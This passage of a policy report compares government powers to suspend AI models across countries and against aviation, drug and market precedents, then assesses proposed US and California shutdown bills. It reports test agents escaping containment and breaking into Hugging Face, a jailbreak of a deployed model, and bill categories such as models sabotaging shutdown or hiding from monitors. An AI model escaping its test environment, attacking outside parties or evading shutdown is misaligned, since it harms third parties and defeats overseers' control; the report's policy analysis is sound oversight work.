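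The Garante published its conditions for lifting the order on April 11. By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain its data use, state a valid legal basis for training, let people object to it and have false information about them corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. It had more time to introduce proper age checks. OpenAI met the first set of conditions and restored the service on April 28, four weeks after the block began. The Garante kept investigating, so the service reopened before the legal questions were settled.

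The Garante next questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. On January 28, 2025, it gave the company 20 days to explain what data it collected, where it stored them and how it had trained the model. DeepSeek replied almost at once that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

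The DeepSeek order set no end date and, unlike the OpenAI case, did not lead to a quick agreement. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, and the order did not affect copies that Italians ran at home, which would send the company no data.

These cases show that a regulator can close a hosted service within days and reopen it on published conditions. But data protection law covers only some faults, since a model that helps a criminal write an attack program may still handle its users' data lawfully. The Garante would also be less free to act against OpenAI today. In 2023 the company had no European headquarters, so any national regulator could act. It has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which makes Ireland's regulator the lead authority. The Garante could still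 act alone in an emergency, but Article 66 of the GDPR limits such measures to three months.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced model testers in any government, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to do anything.

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers the UK's broadest power. They can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption of energy, money or communications. The emergency may be under way or about to happen, but ministers must believe that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow the government to take over property, so they could probably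 close a data centre or forbid a company in Britain to run a model. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

This power, like the American wartime power over networks, would be hard to justify for a jailbreak that had harmed nobody. Ministers have been very reluctant to use it. Even for Covid-19, they relied on public health law and a new act instead.

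The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has a narrower power to issue enforcement notices, which can ban all processing of personal data. The Data Protection Act 2018 normally gives a company time to appeal before it has to obey a notice, but the commissioner can shorten this to 24 hours in urgent cases. In October 2023 the commissioner threatened Snap with such a notice over the risks that its My AI chatbot posed to children's privacy. Snap then carried out a fuller risk assessment, and the commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without stopping the service.

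Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can ask a court to order internet providers and app stores to block a service. The court can grant an interim order if waiting would be too risky. The act mainly covers search engines and services where people share content with each other. As passed, it did not clearly cover a chatbot that only answers its own user.

Data centres have been part of Britain's critical national infrastructure since September 2024, but that status does not give anyone the power to shut them down. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or put conditions on takeovers of AI companies and data centres, so it is of little use when ownership is not changing. The proposal closest to a shutdown power is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, it would regulate large data centres and let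 ministers direct their operators to act against threats to national security. The bill is meant to protect the centres' own systems from attack. Ministers could argue that it also covers a model attacking others from inside a centre, but it would be safer for the bill to state this explicitly.

### China, South Korea and Vietnam

China controls generative AI mainly before release. The 2023 Interim Measures require providers to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment if their public-facing services could influence opinion. Zhang and colleagues observe that China's rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, with less focus on catastrophes.

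Article 21 of the Interim Measures lets the "relevant competent departments", which include the Cyberspace Administration, the police and the industry ministry, suspend a service. When a provider violates the rules and other laws provide no penalty, these departments can warn it and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses, or without first ordering a correction if the circumstances are serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration tells other bodies under Article 20 to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

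The Cybersecurity Law separately allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a major security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on or approves them. Such limits could isolate a data centre, but they would also affect everyone else in the region. China has also prepared for AI emergencies in more detail than most countries. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover all stages from prevention to recovery. The guidelines are for providers and do not specify which official may order a suspension.

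South Korea has the clearest emergency clause, in Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez cites for its "emergency shutdown" provision. The head of a central government agency may request a shutdown when necessary to prevent urgent danger to someone's life or body. The developer, user or provider of the technology must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to. This exception is the clause's weak point, because a company that disputes the danger will claim to have a justifiable reason.

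Korea's newer AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is slower. The science minister can investigate a suspected breach of the Act's safety or transparency duties and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is too little to deter a frontier developer.

Korea's privacy regulator got quicker results from DeepSeek with a recommendation. In February 2025 the company suspended new downloads of its app while it improved its privacy practices. Existing users could keep using the app, and downloads resumed in late April.

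Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires a system's developer and provider to promptly repair, suspend or withdraw it after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The law is most explicit about official orders in its transitional rules, which let systems already in operation continue for 12 months, or 18 months in health, education and finance, while their owners bring them into compliance. During that time, the state authority responsible for AI can order a system suspended or shut down if it finds a risk of serious harm. Unlike the Commission's interim power, this power does not depend on an infringement.

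Perez also cites the AI Act's requirement that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. The requirement gives this control to the people whom a hospital or employer assigns to oversee the system, not to officials, so it is not a government withdrawal power.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Who can act | What they must find | How fast | Use against a major model |
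|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate | Usually weeks or months | None |
| EU interim measures | European Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and apparent breach | Days | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | Risky system that breaks the Act | Up to 15 working days after an evaluation, then a provisional ban | None known |
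| GDPR | National privacy regulator | Apparent privacy breach | Same day | Italy, 2023 and 2025 |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Threat of serious damage that other laws cannot handle | Same day | None |
| UK Data Protection Act | Information Commissioner | Privacy breach | 24 hours if urgent | None, only a threat to Snap |
| China's Interim Measures | Several regulators | Violation, and either refusal to correct it or serious circumstances | No fixed period | None known for a safety fault |
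| South Korea's emergency shutdown | Head of a central agency | Urgent danger to life or body | Same day | None known |
| Vietnam's transitional rules | State AI authority | Risk of serious harm | No fixed period | None known |

Italy's regulator applied a general privacy law, which it had enforced for years, to services that any Italian could open and test. The Commission has a broader power over models, but it only began enforcing it in August and has to learn about private tests from the companies that ran them. Its slower start is therefore weak evidence that the AI Act cannot work in an emergency. South Korea's clause looks better than either as written, but a dispute over what counts as a justifiable reason could cause the delay the clause was meant to prevent.

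Most of these governments would also be acting against systems that run abroad. OpenAI could comply with Italy's order by blocking Italian users while ChatGPT continued everywhere else. Blocking European users would protect them from a faulty chatbot, but it would not stop an agent on an American server from attacking a European hospital. The Commission could fine the developer and threaten its access to the European market, which would pressure a company that wants European customers. European officials would still need the developer, its cloud company or the American government to stop the agent within hours.

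## How aviation, medicine and finance stage emergency action

Regulators of aircraft, medicines and financial markets have decades of experience with emergency orders. Their laws specify who may stop an activity and on what grounds, and usually what has to happen before it resumes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic left much of this unspecified. These regulators can also take milder measures, which have sometimes failed.

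### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with most aircraft faults through airworthiness directives, which are binding instructions to operators to inspect or repair a type of aircraft, or to change how they operate it. It issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share. Normally it invites public comment first. In urgent cases it sends an emergency directive straight to operators, who may have to comply before the next flight.

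The FAA tried this milder measure on the Boeing 737 MAX. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive giving airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual for cases where a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its own nose down. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

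The FAA at first maintained that it had no data showing the Boeing 737 MAX was unsafe. It grounded the aircraft on March 13, hours after Canada had joined some 40 other countries in barring it, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new information from the wreckage and better satellite tracking. The FAA did not claim to know the cause, but this evidence indicated "some similarities" between the crashes, enough to investigate whether they shared a cause.

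The legal test is whether an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The FAA's order let aircraft already in the air land, and airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft for storage, testing or repair. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The order would last until the FAA's head found it no longer necessary. Like Lutnick's letter, it had no end date, but the FAA published its evidence with the order.

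The grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA replaced it with a directive that required airlines to install new flight-control software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training. The FAA also inspected each newly built MAX itself instead of leaving that to Boeing.

A narrower fault led to a much shorter grounding. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and within three weeks it let each one return to service after an inspection.

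### Medicine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with a clinical hold. The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, or too little information to judge the risk, so a company gains nothing by withholding information. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing within 30 days. A partial hold might limit the dose or stop new patients from joining. After the company responds to the hold, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the trial resumes only if the FDA agrees.

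Once a drug is on sale, the usual measure is a recall. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes:

- Class I: a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II: temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: harm is unlikely.

For most drugs the FDA can request a recall but not order one.

The strongest power belongs to the health secretary, who can immediately suspend a drug's approval if it presents an "imminent hazard" to public health. The company gets a hearing afterwards. *Imminent hazard to the public health*, a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the secretary to act at any point in a chain of events that could lead to harm, before anyone is injured.

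A secretary first used this power in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin, and nobody appears to have used it on a drug since. Phenformin could cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. FDA staff estimated that it was killing between four and 60 patients a month, and that ordinary withdrawal would take another six to 12 months. Even the emergency route took months, because the secretary acted three months after a consumer group petitioned him and then gave patients and doctors another 90 days before general sales ended. A small number of patients who needed the drug could still get it.

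Doctors and patients sued, arguing that an imminent hazard means a crisis. Judge Corcoran rejected that argument in *Memorandum and Order*. He considered a hazard imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before an ordinary proceeding could realistically finish. The secretary had also weighed the risk of taking patients off the drug, the other treatments available, and how likely the FDA was to withdraw it eventually. Corcoran accepted those criteria and did not think disagreement among respectable scientists made the secretary's decision arbitrary.

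According to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, a later secretary compared the death rate from two blood disorders linked to the arthritis drug phenylbutazone with the rates in the phenformin decision. She found no imminent hazard and asked for new warnings on the label.

The power is rarely used, partly because the secretary cannot delegate it, so a cabinet member has to make a technical decision personally. Companies also often comply without it. FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), filed in a case about the abortion pill mifepristone, explains that the agency often issues a public warning or asks a company to withdraw a product. In April 2020 it asked every maker of the heartburn drug ranitidine to withdraw it. Companies have a reason to agree, because a drug they stop selling voluntarily generally keeps its approval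 and can return fairly easily, according to *US postmarketed drug removals*. After a formal withdrawal, the company has to apply again.

If the company refuses, the FDA's remaining options are slow. Under the deadlines in the FDA's brief, a disputed label change can take about 90 days, even without an appeal, and new limits on prescribing can take 300 days. Withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took about two and a half years, more than four times as long as approving it, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. Congress has since created a faster procedure for withdrawing some drugs.

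Even deaths do not always lead to a suspension. In March 2026 the FDA linked Tavneos, which treats a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, to 76 liver injuries, eight of them fatal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 drug safety fronts to watch*. In April the FDA chose the ordinary withdrawal procedure. Amgen, the manufacturer, disputes the FDA's case. The company is entitled to notice and a chance for a public hearing before any final decision, according to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*.

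### Finance

American stock exchanges stop trading automatically when the S&P 500 share index falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The SEC made these rules permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), after they had stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

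The commission can also suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days if it believes this is necessary to protect investors and the public interest, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. After a suspension ends, brokers must review specific information about the company before they can again quote prices for shares that trade outside the main exchanges, the SEC explains. The commission once evaded the time limit by renewing a suspension every ten days for more than a year. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* that it could not keep renewing a suspension without new grounds.

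Bank regulators have much less discretion. In the 1980s they let many insolvent savings banks stay open, which increased the losses. In 1991 Congress responded by requiring regulators to take set measures based on a bank's capital, which is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The main ratio compares capital with assets weighted by risk, and banks must meet several others.

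| Band | Capital ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 per cent or more | No special limits |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 to under 10 per cent | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | 6 to under 8 per cent | Plan to rebuild capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6 per cent | At least one further step, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
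| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2 per cent of total assets or less | Usually a government takeover within 90 days |

### The measures compared

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Test for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency airworthiness directive | Unsafe condition likely in aircraft of the same design | FAA | None | Required repair or inspection |
| Grounding order | Air safety emergency requiring immediate action | Head of the FAA | None | FAA finds the order no longer necessary |
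| Clinical hold | Unreasonable risk or too little information | FDA | None, but 30 days to answer the company | FDA accepts the company's response |
| Drug recall | Defective or dangerous product | Usually the company | None | Company corrects the defect |
| Drug suspension | Imminent hazard to public health | Health secretary personally | None, but an expedited hearing | Outcome of the hearing |
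| Market-wide halt | Index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent | Nobody, it is automatic | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | None |
| SEC trading suspension | Needed to protect investors and the public interest | SEC | Ten business days | None on main exchanges, a broker's review elsewhere |
| Bank capital measures | Capital falls into a lower band | Bank regulator, with some steps mandatory | Depends on the band | Capital rises above the threshold |

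### Do these precedents fit AI?

Bank capital rules and market halts depend on a number that everyone calculates the same way, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Anthropic and the government could not agree on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, so a rule that automatically restricted a model at a given level of danger would have had no agreed measure to trigger it.

This is a good reason not to copy the automatic measures yet, but a weaker objection to powers that rest on judgement. The FAA grounded the MAX because its two crashes might have shared a cause, and the health secretary suspended phenformin although the highest estimate of monthly deaths was 15 times the lowest. However, both could base their decisions on deaths that had already occurred. An official faced with a jailbreak that nobody has exploited has to predict whether it will cause harm, as well as how much.

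Good numbers can also be misleading. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until it failed in March 2023, because its capital ratio left out most of the losses on its bonds. A test of a model's hacking ability could similarly miss a danger that the test's designers had not thought of.

Closing one AI model does not make the public safer if every major model has a similar weakness and users switch to another. By contrast, airlines could fly other aircraft when the FAA grounded the MAX, and most phenformin patients could change treatment. The phenformin plaintiffs made a version of the argument about shared faults, but Corcoran held that the secretary could deal with one dangerous drug before the others. That answers the legal complaint about unfairness, but not the safety problem.

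The ranitidine request shows how a regulator can act against every manufacturer at once, but it worked partly because patients had other heartburn drugs. Shutting down every frontier model would leave hospitals, companies and security teams without a close substitute. A 15-minute halt like the stock market's would be far less disruptive but would also achieve little, since traders can use the time to reconsider prices while a faulty model would return with the same fault.

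Aviation is a poor comparison for open-weight models. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAX aircraft in early 2019, and regulators knew where they were. Medicine left in people's homes eventually runs out, unlike downloaded weights. Hosted models are easier to repair than aircraft because the provider can fix them centrally, while mechanics had to work on every MAX separately.

The FAA and the FDA had already approved the aircraft or drug, so they also had test data and a standard that it had to meet again. That advantage would be hard to copy quickly. No such standard existed for models, so Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to negotiate one during the shutdown. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) explore an approval system for AI modelled on aviation, drug and nuclear regulation, but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A law that created a suspension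 power but no system of prior approval would have to set the standard itself.

The older systems also began without good measurements, which is the best reply to the measurement objection. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The law required no safety tests, and officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which legally meant that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The Commerce Department was in much the same position in June 2026. Congress required proof of safety in 1938. It did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962, after thalidomide had caused limb deformities in more than 10,000 children abroad, according to DePeau-Wilson's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*.

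The stock market's thresholds were also crude at first. After the crash of October 1987, the exchanges introduced trading halts in 1988, triggered when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. As share prices rose, the same number of points represented a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 the halts closed the market after a drop of about 7 per cent, and the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds. Those were too high to stop trading in the "flash crash" of 2010, so regulators approved the lower ones in use today, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

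This history gives a convincing reason not to delay all emergency powers until researchers can measure danger precisely. Drug companies produced better evidence because the law required it. But regulators often learned from disasters where to set their rules, and Mark and Scher argue that acting only after a catastrophe may be too late for an AI system that surpasses human intelligence. Their argument is strong for irreversible harms but less relevant to a fault like the one in Fable 5, where a wrong decision in either direction would probably have been recoverable.

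For faults of that kind, the SEC's suspension is probably the best template, because it lets officials act on incomplete evidence and limits how long a mistake can last. Under the same ten-day rule, the June 12 order would have expired near the end of the month, about when Lutnick began to lift it, and he would have needed new grounds to keep the models offline longer.

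## Who may issue an emergency order, and on what evidence

Members of Congress proposed a dedicated emergency power within weeks of the June order. On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) the same day. Lieu and Obernolte had both signed the June letter asking Lutnick what evidence he had and what would end his order. Their bills have very different rules on what evidence an order requires and what ends it.

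In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch and accept outside safety audits. But according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked state agencies on September 18 how to require both, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and also recommends letting the state order a shutdown itself.

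None of these powers exists yet. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. The FRONTIER Act had evidently not passed by November 18, when Newsom complained of a federal "failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California's legislators can introduce bills from December 7, according to a later CalMatters story. Al Bayan reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

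| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce secretary | State officials, not yet specified |
| What must be true | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control, and the company cannot or will not act |
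| Warning to the company | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | The company gets the first chance to contain the problem |
| How long the order lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Until the imminent danger has passed |

### Which models and companies

The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to third parties, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to update these definitions by rule and then revise them every year.

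The revenue threshold exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could release a powerful hacking model before it had many customers, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them. Which models meet the cost threshold also depends on the price of computing. If cloud prices fell by half, a model that had barely qualified would no longer qualify unless CISA changed the rule.

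The FRONTIER Act counts computing operations instead and, like SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26. Its emergency power applies to any developer of such a model, regardless of revenue. Other duties depend on the developer's size, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that each tier of developers must also meet the requirements for the tiers below it. The Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the law if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

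An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally also cover versions of the restricted model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and new models trained largely on its outputs. A developer therefore could not make a small change and relaunch the model under another name. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer violate it, which could include a cloud company.

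### An incident that has happened, or one that might

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
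- A model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

Officials could act on most of these incidents even if they caused no harm, such as when a model hid from its monitors. But they could not act on a well-founded prediction that a model would do so next week. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which suggests more room to act on predictions than the bill's text allows.

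The loss-of-control category is also very broad. A coding agent that deletes a test it cannot pass has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The bill deals with this by requiring any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That limits how much an official can demand, but they could still intervene over something minor.

The FRONTIER Act bases emergency orders on predicted harm. The Commerce secretary must find that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to it in one of the ways the act lists, such as giving help with a weapon beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

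The bill's definition of "imminent" makes this standard considerably weaker than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to such an event. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, even if the disaster itself is years away. A model that might one day help someone cause a billion dollars of damage presents that risk now, so many powerful models could qualify. A judge would probably read "imminent" as adding some further requirement. Congress could settle the matter by adopting the test from the phenformin case, which was whether serious harm was likely before an ordinary proceeding could finish.

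California's proposal would also let officials act before harm occurs. According to UA.News, it would require compelling evidence, a much higher standard than a credible reason to worry. The choice between these standards could decide a case like Fable 5, where experts who had seen the same report disagreed about how serious it was.

An advantage of requiring that a company "cannot or will not" act is that a developer can avoid an order by containing the problem quickly. The condition is harder to apply when the company thinks there is little to contain. In June, Anthropic would have said that its existing safeguards were a sufficient response, and an official would have had to decide whether that counted as refusing to act.

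Regular testing could give officials better evidence than a telephone call from a competitor or supplier. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers run prescribed tests for dangerous capabilities at set intervals, as a real-time indicator of catastrophic risk. This would work best for a model whose capabilities are growing. It would have helped less in June, when both sides accepted that the underlying model was very capable at hacking but disagreed about whether its safeguards would hold. To help settle a dispute like that, the tests would have to cover safeguards too.

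The FRONTIER Act makes limited use of this idea. If the Commerce Department has published relevant test methods, the secretary must apply them before issuing a final order. The secretary can issue a provisional order, the kind that matters in the first hours of an emergency, without applying them.

### Who decides, and who advises

The Kill Switch Act would have the Homeland Security secretary act through CISA and consult the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. This would improve on the June order, which was issued without interagency review. The intelligence director might know whether a hostile government was already exploiting a fault, and Commerce has the model testers. But neither could stop the order, and both serve the same president as the secretary who issues it.

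CISA would also have to move unusually fast, with a 90-day deadline for updating the definitions of covered companies and models. It is responsible for writing the rules under an earlier law on reporting cyber incidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed that law, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary must consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but does not need the under secretary's agreement. The secretary would also appoint the under secretary. One critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, identifies a real weakness, since the bill establishes this post only in a definition. An under secretary without experienced staff would add little to what the secretary already believed.

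Outside assessors would provide more independent evidence. The bill requires the largest developers to hire licensed organizations to examine how they manage catastrophic risk. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary does not have to act on a referral and can issue an order without one.

A statute could go further by letting the secretary act alone for a few days but requiring an assessor's agreement after that. This would make a politically motivated order harder to maintain, but only if the assessors were independent of the developers as well. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports. California's report suggests considering whether state officials should assign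 auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

Another option is to give the decision to a commission. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot measure under which a state commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. It would also review developers' protection plans and certify independent evaluators, so it would already know the companies when an emergency began, whereas a cabinet secretary might not. But several commissioners may take longer to decide than one official, so the commission would need a rule for acting overnight.

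Federal law could also interfere with state emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it does not list emergency shutdowns among these subjects. California might therefore keep the power to issue an emergency order but lose the new reports and audits it would use to decide when to issue one.

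### Notice, duration and penalties

The Kill Switch Act requires no warning before an order. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The bill includes no expiry date for the order and no test for lifting it, although Lieu and his colleagues had asked Lutnick to explain both, among other details. The secretary must report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

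Obernolte's bill has much stronger safeguards. Before issuing a provisional order, the Commerce secretary must normally tell the developer what is wrong and give it a chance to fix the problem. If he thinks there is no time, he must explain why in writing and offer that chance promptly afterwards. Every order must state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The secretary must send each order to Congress within three days.

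A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Even so, 45 days is a long time to keep a model offline on a preliminary judgement. The June order lasted 18 days, and under the FRONTIER Act Lutnick could have kept Fable 5 offline for all 18 without making a full finding. The public might not have seen his reasons either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders.

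The Kill Switch Act would set a daily fine of up to $2 million for general violations, such as failing to maintain the ability to shut a model down, and a fine of up to $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' income from the technology. The department must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so a company would not owe the fine immediately, though each day of noncompliance could count towards it.

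The FRONTIER Act sets a lower maximum fine of $10 million a day but adds up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order. A very rich company might decide it could afford the fine, but its executives would probably take the prison sentence more seriously.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI said the evaluation that led to the July attack "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before OpenAI announced, on July 21, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised stronger protections for future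 training and testing.

The Kill Switch Act seems to fit this event closely, although the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, more than a week before OpenAI's announcement. The bill's exception for testing could still exclude the attack. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test, and that hacking was not an unintended goal because the agents had been told to hack.

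The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI had asked for hacking but had not intended an attack on another company. The exception exists so that developers can provoke bad behaviour safely, and excusing a real attack would not serve that purpose. However, the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying that the exception ends as soon as a model affects anyone outside the test.

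It is also unclear whether Homeland Security could issue orders about the unreleased model. The bill's definition of a covered AI system does not mention release, but its definition of a covered company refers to making "such technology" available to third parties. Homeland Security could argue that OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells and must therefore obey orders about all its expensive models. OpenAI could reply that each model has to meet the test separately. Leaving this dispute unresolved until an attack is under way would be risky.

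The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use, so it would apply to an unreleased model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, any escape from a test environment would be a reportable loss of control, even if nobody gets hurt. The commentary also objects that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. To issue an order, the Commerce secretary would have to predict more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. After hundreds of agents had attacked a real company, he could plausibly argue that the next target might be a hospital or a power grid. The loose definition of "imminent" would help him make that argument, which is a reason to tighten it with care.

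California's proposal would probably not have produced an order. OpenAI restricted access to the research model once it knew what had happened, so the state could not easily have claimed that it would not act. During the attack, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. A company in that position arguably "cannot" act, but the state would not have known which company to order.

An authority can issue an emergency order only once it learns of an incident. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, and California's report recommends 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophic risk. None of these deadlines would have stopped the July attack, because the period starts when the company finds out. An order would have been more useful afterwards, to prevent OpenAI from running similar tests until it had better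 containment. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI in August to hold off on such tests until then, but they had no means of requiring it.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Lieu and Moran cited the June 12 order when they announced the Kill Switch Act, PYMNTS reports, but their bill would not have authorized that order. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, and the model did what they asked. It did not resist a shutdown, hide from a monitor or cause damage. If a criminal had later used the same jailbreak to do $100 million of damage, Homeland Security could have treated this as conduct the developer did not intend, but an order at that point would have come too late to prevent the damage.

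Lutnick would have had a better chance under the FRONTIER Act. He could have said that only Fable 5's safeguards prevented public access to a model that could help build cyber weapons, and that an attack with such a weapon could cause $1 billion in damage. A preliminary determination would have been enough for a provisional order that afternoon.

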